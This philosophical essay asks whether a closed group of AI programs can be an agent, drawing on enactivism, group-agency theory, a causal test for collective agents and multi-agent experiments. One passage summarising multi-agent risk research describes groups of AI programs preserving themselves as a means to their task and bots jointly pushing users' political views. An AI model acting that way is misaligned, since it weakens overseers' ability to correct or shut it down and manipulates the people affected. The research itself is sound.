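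Jaeger takes the distinction between small and large worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as chess, every problem is well-defined, with a starting state, a target state and a finite set of computations that might lead from one to the other. Jaeger thinks algorithms are always in a small world, made up of their code, their data and the computer system they run on. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous or misleading, and they have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it.

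To do that, an organism has to pick out what is relevant. If this were a well-defined search, something would first have to define the search by deciding what was relevant to it, and so on without end. Jaeger concludes that no algorithm can solve the problem in general. Even a bacterium can cope with the problem, because it has evolved ways of telling food from poison.

The tasks in a closed group are less well-defined than they seem, although the group resembles a small world in that everything in it is a file, a message or the result of running some code. The messages that the programs could post are finite in number and could in principle be listed, but no program works through such a list, and an instruction to keep the library in good order doesn't specify a target state. In the compiler project, each copy of Claude had to choose its next problem from a large and changing body of code.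 Barandiaran and Almendros, who agree with Jaeger about agency, say that language models can explain jokes (with some limitations) and follow commands in ordinary language, which are hardly well-defined tasks.

Jaeger could reply that Carlini's tests had already defined the problem for the copies, and that the model got its sense of what matters from human writing. That is a fair point about where the ability came from, but the bacterium also inherited its sense that sugar is food from its ancestors. The remaining difference is that the bacterium dies if it gets this wrong, while nothing happens to the model. Jaeger makes this point himself when he writes that nothing is intrinsically relevant to an algorithm because it doesn't make itself. His argument about worlds therefore depends on the argument about self-maintenance, and it doesn't show that a closed group would be bad at messy problems.

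### A group that repairs itself

In the formal version of Barandiaran's definition, an individual is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and keeps at least one other going. Any of them would run down if cut off from the rest. Whatever the network needs but doesn't support belongs to its environment. None of these authors analyzes a closed group of AI systems in detail, so the following is an inference from the definition.

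If one of the ten programs loses its connection to the others, its files stay as they were and anyone could restart it a year later, whereas a piece of a bacterium would have decayed long before then. The programs therefore seem to fail the definition. But the definition is about processes, and the programs' conversation is a process. If each program runs only when another sends it a message, its activity depends on the others and would stop without them. It would be odd if this were enough, because two answering machines that kept setting each other off would then also count as an individual. In practice, a script usually restarts the programs, as one did in the compiler project, so their activity depends on a script that doesn't depend on them.

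Now suppose that the programs keep one another running. The first checks that the second is running and restarts it from a stored copy if it has crashed. The second does the same for the third, and so on to the tenth, which does the same for the first. Every program crashes sooner or later, so without the ring they would all eventually stop. Each depends on one neighbour and sustains another, which appears to meet the definition. The group also needs electricity and processors that it doesn't make, but that doesn't disqualify it, since bacteria don't make their own sugar either. It also shouldn't matter that an engineer designed the ring, because Barandiaran and colleagues accept that an agent may owe its origin to other agents.

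They also say that the system as a whole has to do the regulating. If an eleventh program restarted the others according to a fixed rule, it would be an outside constraint on them, even if it ran on the same machine. A ring that always followed one fixed rule might have the same problem. The case that the ring acts would be stronger if its programs changed how they repaired one another depending on what went wrong.

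Jaeger would reject even that, because restarting a program means loading a file that already exists, while a cell makes the enzymes that make the cell. He also objects to separating software from hardware, since a cell's genes carry the code for the enzymes that read them, so the code produces the machinery it runs on. He accepts that computers can imitate self-production, as researchers have shown with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow simple rules, and with programs whose operations rewrite their own rules. But he thinks these imitations will always be incomplete, and that software would have to make its own hardware to get past the limits of an algorithm. A group confined to a message board and a code interpreter could not do that.

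A self-repairing group could therefore be an individual by Barandiaran's definition but not by Jaeger's. They disagree about whether a system only has to maintain its organisation or must also make its own material. Jaeger's requirement seems too strict for a general account of agency, because it would rule out anything with hardware made elsewhere, however it behaved. But it does explain why the ring feels like a trick. If all ten programs crashed at once, somebody could restart them from the same files without losing anything.

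### Programs that can run out of credit

Developers can also give programs something that resembles hunger. Suppose the engineer gives each of the ten programs an account of computing credit. Every call to the model uses some credit, every successful repair to the library adds some, and a program with none left stops running. Does such a program have something at stake, or only a variable called "energy"?

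That depends on what happens when the balance reaches zero. If the number appears in the program's instructions but nothing else depends on it, it is just a label. If the program stops but the engineer restarts it the next morning with its notes intact, running out is like losing a game. If the program stops for good and the system deletes the program's notes, the case that it has lost something is stronger.

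Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, draw a similar line. They accept simulated bodies and call a system precarious if the conditions for its continuation can get worse, depend partly on what it does, and affect how it later behaves. An external score isn't enough. They give only partial credit to AI players in the game *Among Us*, which can kill one another or vote one another out, because training rewards the team for winning, and elimination is just one event in the game. They also give partial credit to a simulated robot with variables for hunger and thirst, because it can continue as before when these run down. They think six existing systems meet all their conditions. In one of these, fallen agents can revive, so including it seems generous by their own standard.

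An enactivist can object that even permanent deletion doesn't give a program stakes of its own. When a bacterium starves, the reactions that maintain it run out of material, and changing the definition of starvation wouldn't save it. The engineer could save a program by changing one line of code so that accounts close at minus 100 instead of zero. The program itself would have worked perfectly throughout. Jaeger adds that an algorithm doesn't spend energy to persist, since anyone can store it, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it performs.

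This difference matters, but it doesn't settle the question. When a company goes bankrupt depends on the law and its creditors, but bankruptcy can still end the company. Running a program can have a real cost too. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six language-model agents on the open internet a monthly budget and treated running out as death. They say that this makes persistence a norm for the agents, which also rewrite the files that start their next sessions. They don't claim to have created artificial life, and people still did much of the maintenance. The researchers created accounts, repaired failures, and lengthened one agent's wake-up interval when it was spending most of its daily budget on waking up at night.

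Credit is most like food when the program's work earns the credit, the credit keeps the program working, and nobody has a backup. A program that fails to earn enough credit then stops for good. Barandiaran's definition requires only that a system's adjustments help maintain some of the processes that make it up, so such a program arguably has a norm of its own, though a minimal one. But the operator could remove the danger at any time by copying the program.

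It would be hard to tell from the programs' behaviour whether the stakes made any difference. Language models learn from much writing about hunger and debt, so a program might write anxiously about its balance even if the balance had no effect on it. One could test this by giving two groups of programs the same messages about credit but connecting the accounts to consequences in only one group. If both groups behaved alike, the wording would explain their behaviour better than the stakes would. Chen and Chen made a related comparison with an artificial agent that learns which ways of speaking make a partner more willing to protect it. When they reset its body, its words still affected the partner but not its own chances of survival.

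### Life, habits and other people

The three conditions may define life rather than agency. Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is enough for agency but isn't required, and Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the conditions don't mention life. But the clearest examples are all organisms, and Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still traces agency from self-sustaining protocells to human autonomy. People also do many things that have nothing to do with staying alive, such as finishing a crossword, and some that put their lives at risk. It would be strange if these counted as actions only because the people doing them have bodies that maintain themselves.

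Enactivists answer that a system can maintain itself at levels other than metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that support one another and continue only because the person keeps acting on them. For example, a philosopher works hard to write a good paper because she thinks of herself as a philosopher, and the habits that make her one are at stake. Barandiaran and colleagues had already suggested in 2009 that robots might be a good way to study this kind of autonomy, which they called almost unexplored.

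This deals with the crossword, but it also makes it easier for software to qualify. Suppose the ten programs get into the habit of ending each message with a list of what they haven't checked. Each does so because the other messages on the board have such a list, and the other programs remind any that leave it out. If they all stopped for long enough, the practice would die out. The habit would then guide the programs' activity, depend on that activity to survive, and include a norm that the programs enforce themselves.

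Such a habit is probably the closed group's best chance of meeting the enactive conditions, and unlike the credit scheme, it doesn't need an engineer to invent a danger. But the group itself would have to sustain the habit. If the model had learned it from human programmers during training, it would come back in the next session whatever the group did. Someone could check by clearing the board and seeing whether the lists returned.

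Including habits makes the conditions much less restrictive. A chain letter also survives by getting itself copied, and few people would call it an agent. *A Matter of Time* (2026) credits enactivism with a real insight about self-producing systems but makes a related complaint, that it leaves agency at the level of "suggestive metaphors". Barandiaran and colleagues accept that their definition is incomplete. Ideally, they say, one could take a model with unlabelled variables and work out almost automatically where the agent was, what its norms were and whether it was acting. Without such a method, it's hard to say how much self-maintenance a habit needs. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open the possibility that some new kind of digital system will turn out to be an agent.

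Another reply is that language models can play a part in agency without being agents. It comes from "4E" (embodied, embedded, enactive and extended) approaches to the mind, on which a person's thinking can include notebooks, tools and other people. Barandiaran and Almendros think a language model can be more closely involved than a notebook. When it completes a writer's sentences as she types, she may accept words she didn't choose and regard them as her own. They call this "midtended" agency, because the intention forms partly between the writer and the machine.

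This is plausible for someone writing with an AI system, but it depends on the writer. Tomczyk's argument has the same limit, since she uses the enactive approach to defend the agency of larger systems that include people. A closed group includes no people while it runs. Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" because its output comes from an enormous body of human writing. On this description, the ten programs would be copies of the library exchanging messages, with no writer to accept the words as her own.

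## The view that the group itself can become an agent

We say that companies sue one another, courts overturn their own rulings and states sign treaties. It would be hard to explain why a company closed a factory by describing its employees one at a time. Some philosophers think that groups can literally do these things. On their view, a group is an agent if its joint behaviour is best explained as the pursuit of one goal, whether or not any member has that goal. The ten programs might then form an agent even if none of them is an agent on its own.

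List and Pettit, in *Group agency and supervenience*, argue that group agents differ from other groups because they can mimic how an individual acts. Roughly, the group needs something that works like beliefs and desires, and a way of acting on them. In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, List (2021) later drew a parallel between such groups and AI systems, since both are goal-directed agents that aren't human, and asked whether either could be responsible for what it does. A group made of AI systems belongs to both categories.

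### How a group can disagree with its members

Suppose three of the ten programs have to decide whether to add a patch to the library. Let p be "the patch is correct" and q be "the patch is worth the extra code". They should add it only if "p and q" is true. They vote as follows:

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program B | Yes | No | No |
| Program C | No | Yes | No |
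| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent, even though each program's own views are consistent. The group accepts that the patch is correct and that it is worth the extra code, but denies that it is both. A person who held these views would be confused, and a group that holds them has no sensible way to decide what to do.

The group could fix this by voting only on p and q and deriving the rest from those votes. It would then accept "p and q", although two of its three members reject it. Suppose there is also a third condition, that the patch has documentation, and each program votes against a different condition. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the group concludes that the patch meets all three, which every member denies. The group could instead vote only on "p and q" and leave the patch out, but to stay consistent it would have to give up p or q, although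 a majority accepts each.

*Groups with Minds of Their Own* gives a legal example with the opposite result. A court must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant was forced to confess. One judge thinks only the first happened, another thinks only the second did, and the third thinks neither did. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, so the court will order one if it votes directly on the outcome. It will refuse one if it votes on each ground separately, because each ground has only one supporter.

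List and Pettit conclude that a rational group's judgment on a proposition can't generally be a function of what its members think about that proposition. It has to depend on their whole sets of judgments, which *Group agency and supervenience* calls "set-wise" dependence. In Moen's account of the argument for group agency, a judgment that few or none of the members hold must belong to the group itself, and we will overlook how much control the group has over its own judgments unless we treat it as an agent.

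*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) objects that this argument is invalid. A group may have to believe what few of its members believe, and its belief in one proposition may depend on their attitudes to others, but it doesn't follow that facts about the group are hard to reduce to facts about the members or to predict from them. That seems right, since anyone who knew how the three programs had voted on p and q, and the rule for combining the votes, could easily work out the group's verdict. List and Pettit also say that group agency is nothing mysterious. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the voting problem and finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that the problem is about how to design institutions and has little bearing on whether groups have minds.

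Design is particularly important for AI systems because somebody has to write the rule. If an engineer's script collects votes on p and q and works out the rest, the engineer deserves the credit for the group's consistency. The programs would deserve more of it if they noticed the contradiction on their message board and agreed to reopen one of the votes. Program B could also exploit the rule to keep the patch out by pretending to doubt p. The group would then reject p by two votes to one and conclude that the patch is incorrect, though only program C believes this. If the programs are copies of one model with the same notes, they may rarely disagree, and the group's opinion will then just be the opinion of each member.

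### Goals that no member has

Researchers in AI safety worry about a similar possibility for more practical reasons. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "emergent agency" for goals or capabilities that a group has and its members lack. Their example is a termite colony. One termite may be unable to build a mound, but the colony builds them very well, so the colony has an emergent capability. It also has an emergent goal, because we can predict much of what the colony does by assuming it aims to build a mound, but little of what one termite does by assuming the same of it. Like Dung, Hammond, Chan and colleagues take this approach to goals from Dennett.

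Hammond and colleagues illustrate a dangerous capability with three narrow systems, one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises new chemicals. Together they might design and test dangerous compounds that none of them could have produced alone. They illustrate a dangerous goal with moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only tries to increase engagement or to filter out content that people dislike, but together the bots might slowly push users' political opinions in one direction. Hammond and colleagues add that programs which come to rely on one another might preserve the group as a means to finishing their task, even if no single program would try to preserve itself. The ring of programs that restart one another would be an obvious place to look for this.

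Hammond and colleagues admit that this is rather speculative. In early 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those built on language models. They were writing before the attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, which involved several hundred AI agents. The nearest example they could cite was a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that builds large structures without central coordination. AI agents can copy themselves and share information more easily than termites can, which may make it easier for a group of them to become an agent.

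The moderation bots also show how hard it would be to recognise an emergent goal. If users' opinions shift, the bots could be jointly pursuing that shift, or it could be a side effect of showing people what keeps them reading. Finding out would require interfering, for example by having the site block the kind of post that was changing people's minds. If the bots then adjust so that opinions keep moving the same way, it becomes reasonable to say that the group has a political goal. If opinions stop moving, the shift was probably a side effect.

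### A causal test for collective agents

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) formalise this sort of reasoning mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. On their account, a group is a collective agent if we can successfully predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed, whether or not its members share intentions or have minds.

The analysis begins by separating events from mechanisms. An event might be the choice a program makes on Tuesday, or the result of running its code. A mechanism is the rule that produces the event, such as the program's policy for making choices, or the probability that a certain kind of edit breaks a software library. A modeller can change one mechanism and see whether others change in response.

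They then define a single agent. A utility function U gives each possible outcome a number. A mechanism is an agent, relative to that function and some standard of rationality, if it responds rationally to every setting of the other mechanisms. The standard they mostly use is the best response. A policy s is a best response in context c if no alternative policy s′ would do better on average:

E[U | s, c] ≥ E[U | s′, c], for every s′

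Context matters because almost any behaviour looks purposeful if we see it in only one situation. A program that always posts "done" looks competent as long as the software library needs no repairs. To count as an agent that keeps the library working, it would have to do something other than post "done" when a function broke.

Next they need to say when a simple model of a whole group is faithful to a detailed model of its parts. A function τ translates detailed events into the events of the simple model, and a function ω translates changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the simple ones. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every change y that ω can translate,

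P(τ(detailed events), after change y) = P(simple events, after change ω(y))

For an abstraction to be valid, altering the detailed system and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising the system first and then altering the summary. In the "strong" version, every possible change to the summary also corresponds to some change in the detailed system. A group of agents counts as a collective agent if it has a valid abstraction in which a single agent takes its place.

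### The actor and the critic

Their main example comes from reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards. An actor-critic system has two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and tries to make those predictions accurate. The actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part is trying to maximise the reward itself, but the system as a whole seems to be.

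Suppose one action leads to a good state 20% of the time, and a second does so 70% of the time. A good state brings a reward with probability 0.9, and a bad state with probability 0.1. A perfect critic predicts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for the first action and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for the second, so the actor chooses the second. If we swap the actions' effects, the critic swaps its predictions and the actor switches to the first.

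The pair can be replaced with a single agent that chooses the action with the highest expected reward. This agent makes the same choices as the pair before and after the swap. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it always will, whatever the probabilities, so the single agent is a valid abstraction of the pair. An existing rule for reading incentives off a causal diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state it ends up in, although the whole system clearly seems to have one. Other researchers had already proposed redrawing the pair as one agent, but without arguing that this was legitimate, and the proof provides that argument.

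Two of the ten programs could work in a similar way. One might write whichever patch its partner predicts will pass the tests, while the partner aims only to predict test results correctly. The pair would then be aiming at a library that passes its tests, even though neither program has that aim itself.

The result is limited because the simple model leaves out the critic and so can't represent a change to it. If somebody tampered with the critic so that it gave high predictions to bad actions, the actor would start choosing those actions, and describing the pair as a reward-maximiser would no longer be accurate. The pair behaves like one agent as long as its parts work properly. A brain injury can also disrupt people's pursuit of their goals, so this dependence doesn't seem a good reason to deny that the pair is an agent.

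### When a group is not an agent

Any mechanism can pass the test if U gives every outcome the same score, because every policy is then equally good and the mechanism counts as a perfectly rational agent. Since this description fits any behavior, it predicts nothing. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if it behaves differently in at least two contexts, even when it observes the same things. This is a weak requirement, and they use it mainly to show that some groups don't meet it.

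Another of their examples shows that sharing a goal isn't enough to make a group an agent. Suppose two programs must each choose between an old file format and a new one. Each gets 1 point if both choose the old format, 2 points if both choose the new one, and nothing if they choose differently. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick the new format. But if both programs are using the old one, neither can gain by switching alone, so each is giving its best response and both keep the old format. Since the two programs can end up in a situation that a single agent would avoid, a single best-responding agent isn't a valid abstraction of the pair.

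The problem goes away if each program reasons as though it moves first and the other will adapt. Both then choose the new format, and the pair behaves like one agent. So whether two programs form a collective agent can depend on how they reason about each other, even when their goals are identical. A message board might also help, since one program could propose the switch and wait for the other to agree.

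Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a proposition that rules out collective agency in some cases. Suppose that each mechanism inside the supposed group agent stays the same whatever happens to the mechanisms outside it, and that the simple model keeps every distinction between the inputs the group receives. Then no strong abstraction can turn the group into a non-trivial agent, because if no member would change how it responds to its inputs, the group won't either.

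Whether this applies to the ten programs depends on how we describe them. The neural network behind them doesn't change while they run. If we count their notes and messages as inputs, their policies are fixed and the proposition seems to rule out a non-trivial collective agent. If we instead count the notes as part of each program's policy, the policies change whenever the programs learn something new about the library, and the proposition no longer applies. Floridi and Sanders's criteria depended on a similar choice.

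### Five countries and a thousand voters

Jørgensen and colleagues tried out their account on simulated voters. They divided 1,000 citizens among five countries, and each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the total for all five countries, and a, b and d differ from person to person. Citizens therefore like some pollution at home, but dislike too much of it and dislike the global total. The researchers then reduced some citizens' appetite for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new result.

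The researchers asked whether they could predict the result by ignoring the citizens and treating each country as a single agent with a utility function of the same form. They trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to learn how changes in the citizens' appetites should change the countries' appetites. They then tested the predictions on 500 further examples, against a baseline that always predicted that pollution levels would not change.

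They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make it worth their while to be honest, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under the third rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides for the whole country. The errors below are added up across the five countries:

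| Voting rule | Error when countries are agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | Down 95.0% |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | Down 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | Up 9.3% |

Treating a country as an agent therefore improved the predictions under the first two rules, but made them slightly worse when a random citizen was in charge. This makes sense, because a country run by a different person on each occasion has no stable preferences, even if each of them is perfectly rational. The result also fits List and Pettit's point that a group's attitudes depend on how it combines those of its members.

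The VCG result isn't surprising, since adding up utilities of this form gives another utility of the same form. The countries are exactly equivalent to agents in that case, and the remaining error comes from the neural network. The median result is more interesting because nothing guaranteed it, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. For any pollution levels the five countries might have produced, there are appetites that would have led five rational countries to choose those levels. A low error therefore mainly shows that pollution changed in a regular way that the network could learn. A better baseline would have been another network that predicted pollution directly, without treating the countries as agents.

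Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept. Its voters were equations, and the paper only proposes applying the method to groups of language models. The paper's models describe situations in which every agent has already settled on a policy, so they don't capture programs that never stop adjusting to one another.

### Ten guessers and one hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) reports an experiment with ten copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Each copy guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The copies couldn't send messages, didn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many players there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

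This is hard when the players all think alike. Suppose the target is 123. If all ten copies guess 12, the total of 120 is too low, and if they all move up to 13, the total of 130 is too high. They can alternate between these guesses forever. To win, they might need three players to guess 13 while seven stay at 12, but nobody can tell them who should do which. Groups of people reliably solve the problem by falling into different roles. For example, some react strongly to the feedback while others hardly change their guesses.

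Riedl wanted to know whether the copies formed an integrated group or were ten separate guessers. He looked for synergy, which is information about an outcome that several parts carry jointly and none carries alone. Suppose the next total will be too high exactly when two particular players have just guessed on the same side of their fair shares, and each is equally likely to be on either side, regardless of the other. You can't predict any better whether the total will be too high by knowing one player's side, but you can predict it with certainty by knowing both, so the pair carries 1 bit of information that neither player carries alone.

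One of his measures compares the whole group with its members:

synergy score = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(X₁₀,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)]

Vₜ is how far the group's total is from the target in round t. X₁,ₜ is how far the first copy's guess is from an equal share of the target, and so on up to the tenth copy. I is mutual information, which Klyubin and colleagues also used to define empowerment. A positive score means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each individual guess gives separately. The score can also be negative, because information that all ten copies share is subtracted ten times. Riedl also used a second measure, which tests for synergy between pairs of copies.

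He ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended starting from the middle of the possible range. The second prompt also gave each copy an invented character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the characters and asked each copy to think about what the others might guess and adjust its guess to complement theirs.

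| Prompt | Groups with significant synergy between pairs | Lasting differences between copies | Joint alignment with the group's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | Fewest | None detected |
| Characters | 44% | More | None detected |
| Characters and thinking about others | 18% | Most | Clear |

The last column shows how well three copies' guesses, taken together, predicted the group's next error. Riedl concludes that groups with the plain prompt had synergy but little useful coordination, that the characters made the copies differ in stable ways, and that only the third prompt produced groups whose members were both different from one another and aligned on the target. Which characters a group had apparently didn't matter.

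Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three prompts, so better coordination didn't clearly make the groups win more often. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information the copies share) predicted success on its own. Groups with more of both tended to do better, as one would expect if a team needs different roles as well as a common aim.

The synergy is hard to measure reliably. On the measure in the formula, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, fewer than expected by chance, though a test that combined all the groups was highly significant. On the measure for pairs, the results changed when Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two. Against one baseline, the first two prompts then passed and the third failed, but against a stricter baseline only the third passed. I therefore put more weight on the differences between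 the copies, which he also found with a simpler statistical test, than on any particular amount of synergy.

Other models had mixed success. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, won at most 14% of their games with any prompt, and mostly got stuck going back and forth. Qwen3, a model from Alibaba that reasons at length before answering, got stuck when 8 had been too low and 9 too high. It would repeatedly reread the instructions and look for a whole number between the two, without accounting for the other players having changed their guesses. Riedl had to tell it to repeat its last guess if it reconsidered more than once.

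He also says he isn't trying to show that a group does better than a single agent. In this game it surely wouldn't. The group's problem exists only because its members share control of the total. One player who controlled the whole total could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time.

The experiment also does not show that the ten copies formed a collective agent. Riedl warns against reading sophisticated thinking into synergy, which also appears in much simpler systems. The prompts gave the copies their goal, and the third even suggested that they take complementary roles. Nobody specified which copy should guess high and which should guess low. The copies' reactions to the shared feedback seem to have settled that, which is a real but modest effect of interaction.

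### Is the group agent only a useful description?

One can accept all of this and still doubt that groups act. We say that water seeks its own level and that markets punish weak currencies, but we don't believe that water has plans. Calling a group an agent may likewise be just a convenient way to summarise what its members do. On this objection, the actor and the critic are two pieces of software, and "reward-maximiser" is only our description of the pair.

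Defenders of the behavioural approach can reply that we identify individual agents in the same way. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that people are much easier to predict from their beliefs and preferences than from their neurons. If that justifies saying that a person has goals, it would be arbitrary to reject the same reason for a group. Some philosophers think that an individual mind is made up of smaller agents, in which case a person is a collective agent too.

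The description of a group as an agent can also be wrong. Water flows round a rock as if it wanted to get as low as possible, but it stays in a hollow even when there is lower ground just over the rim. An agent with that goal would find a way over. A valid abstraction has to correctly predict what happens when we change things, which is a stronger requirement than being able to tell a story about the group afterwards. The countries under a random dictator show that some groups don't fit such an abstraction.

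I think this reply shows that a group can literally pursue a goal. But it leaves out at least two things people usually care about when they ask whether something acts.

First, the definition works in the same way whether a group invented its goal or an engineer wrote it into a file. A programmer chose the reward that the actor and critic jointly pursue, so the pair still doesn't own its goal in any interesting sense. An enactivist would add that nothing happens to the pair if it fails. Behaviour often isn't even enough to identify the goal, because different utility functions can lead to the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues say they don't claim to capture everything in the philosophical concept of agency.

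The second difference is that List and Pettit's group has reasons for what it does, because its judgments support one another. If the three programs add the patch because they have accepted p and q, those judgments explain why the group added it, even if two of its members would have left it out. The closest thing the actor and critic have is a table of predictions. The two accounts can also differ in the opposite case, where a committee keeps its judgments perfectly consistent but never acts on them.

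There is still a practical reason to look for collective agents. A complete model of the parts would predict everything that a valid abstraction predicts, but nobody has a complete model of ten language models talking to one another. Someone who examined each program separately might find only harmless aims, as with the moderation bots, and miss what the programs were doing together. Hammond and colleagues note that methods for finding goals inside a single network might not easily find a goal that belongs to a group.

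## The view that agents are made by being held to account

Some philosophers think that acting depends partly on being held to account. On their view, an agent is something that has to answer for what it does, and it gets that standing from others who treat it as answerable. For example, if a friend borrows a car and promises to return it by six, the owner can plan around the promise, complain if the car is late and refuse to lend it again. Nobody would have a right to complain if a talking toy had said the same words.

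Interaction matters more on this view than on the others. A single program with good notes could in principle do most of what ten programs do, but on this view it couldn't give itself the standing of an agent.

Buddeberg, in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, distinguishes three senses of "responsible": being the author of an action and liable for it, having a duty of care for some task, and having to justify one's behaviour with good reasons. The third matters most here, because a system can cause harm or have a job without anyone asking it why it did something.

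### Keeping score of reasons

The American philosopher Robert Brandom developed a detailed account of this kind in *Making It Explicit* (1994). *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) summarises it as the view that speaking a language means taking part in a game of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who asserts something undertakes a commitment, and others can ask what entitles her to it. Each participant keeps score by tracking what the others have committed themselves to and whether they are entitled to it.

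Suppose program A posts that a new sorting function is ready to use. Program B keeps a score of what A has claimed, and adds this claim along with what follows from it, such as that the function works on an empty list. If A says it never tried an empty list, B can object that A claimed more than it was entitled to. A can then run the test, give another reason for the claim or withdraw it. Program C might keep a different score for A because it saw a test that B missed.

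*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses the same view to explain what goes wrong when a language model overstates its evidence. A reader may treat the claim as settled and reason from it, but nobody holds the model to account for the error. Ten programs with a shared record might be more likely to be held to account for such errors than a chatbot whose user has ended the conversation.

Brandom also reserves intentionality, the power of thoughts to be about things, for those who can offer and ask for reasons, and so for language users. This reverses the enactivists' ranking, because it excludes the bacterium swimming towards sugar, while programs that argue in English at least look like candidates. *Brandom and the brutes* argues that there is no good reason for the restriction. If that is right, Brandom has described a sophisticated kind of agency rather than the minimum required for agency.

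Text-only models may not fit Brandom's account very well either. His "strong" version of the theory counts perception and action as part of what gives words their meaning, while the more extreme "hyper-inferentialism" counts only the links between sentences. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) suggests that text-only models may fit the extreme version but not Brandom's, and that models that also handle images could fit his. A code interpreter might bring text-only models a little closer to Brandom's version by giving them some grounding.

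### Could programs give one another this standing?

Fenoglio thinks AI systems that interact only with one another could not gain a real capacity to act. He argues that when a person uses a language model, only the person keeps score. The person decides whether the output is correct, people bear the consequences of relying on it, and an output that nobody takes up has no standing. He argues that exchanges between AI systems may have effects, but without people they amount to a "signal-processing pipeline". On his view, the ten programs' claims and promises would count only once a person read the board.

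In Fenoglio's view, a speaker can undertake a commitment only if it has a position in a practice where others can challenge it, sanction it and withdraw its entitlements. No test of behaviour can show that it has one, just as someone can behave exactly like a citizen of a country without being one. The obstacle for AI systems is therefore not a lack of ability, and he thinks a more capable model would change nothing. He leaves open whether future institutions could put AI systems in such a position.

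But his description of the position doesn't mention humans. People presumably got their standing from one another, since nobody else was there to grant it, so he needs a further reason why programs couldn't do the same. The reasons he offers include that models have no stake in what they say and don't share the background of human activity that makes words intelligible. These reasons concern what models lack, so the dispute isn't only about the position they occupy.

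One of the arguments he relies on may even count in the group's favor. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation returns. Nobody could check whether the diarist had used "S" correctly, so Wittgenstein concluded that it had no real meaning. A program that invents a label in a private file is in a similar position, but if it uses the label on the board, nine others can object. But copies of one model may be poor critics. If they all tend to make the same mistakes, the board is not much better than a diary for catching errors.

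Mutual treatment can also change what it describes. Striano, in *Can Artificial Agents Act?*, borrows an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who noted that calling a quark a quark makes no difference to the quark. Members of other kinds do change with how others describe and treat them. Hacking linked this to consciousness, but Striano thinks it doesn't require any, and that a computer can be a tool or an agent depending partly on how people use and describe it. Programs on a message board certainly respond to descriptions. If the others call A unreliable, those words become part of A's input and can affect what it does next. (Striano himself thinks purposeful behaviour is enough for agency, whether or not anyone demands reasons.)

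### A broken promise

At nine o'clock, agent A promises to send agent B a file of test data by noon, and B puts off its own work until then. The file doesn't arrive by noon. B asks why, and A replies that it had started another job. Their group rates each member by the share of its promises that it has kept. A had kept nine out of ten, so when B records the broken promise, A's rating falls from 90% to 82%. The others give urgent jobs only to members rated above 85%, so A will get none until it has kept three more promises in a row.

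The exchange between A and B already meets much of the social view's standard for agency. A made a commitment that B could rely on, the board has a record of it, and A received a sanction when it failed. B also asked for a reason and got one, and no person took part. But a shop's ordering software can do nearly as much. It can record that a supplier promised to deliver by Friday, mark the delivery late and lower the supplier's score, and few people would say that the software itself was holding anyone to account.

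The agents may not understand the norm. B's rating may only forecast how often A's files arrive. One way to test this is to vary A's excuse for missing the deadline, such as that the machine had crashed at eleven or that B had said it no longer needed the file. If B lowers the rating by the same amount whatever the excuse, it is only forecasting. If B accepts good excuses and rejects bad ones, and A gives warning the next time it expects to be late, they are treating a promise as more than a prediction.

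Understanding a promise may require reasoning about what others believe. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, discusses Paul Grice's theory of communication, on which a speaker must intend the listener to recognise that the speaker intends a certain response. A would have to intend B to recognise that A wants B to rely on the promise, so A needs beliefs about what B believes. Ward found mixed evidence that language models can reason this way. They sometimes did better than people on tests of such reasoning, but their results depended heavily on wording and training. Newer models may be more consistent, though a high score wouldn't settle whether a model understands what it owes.

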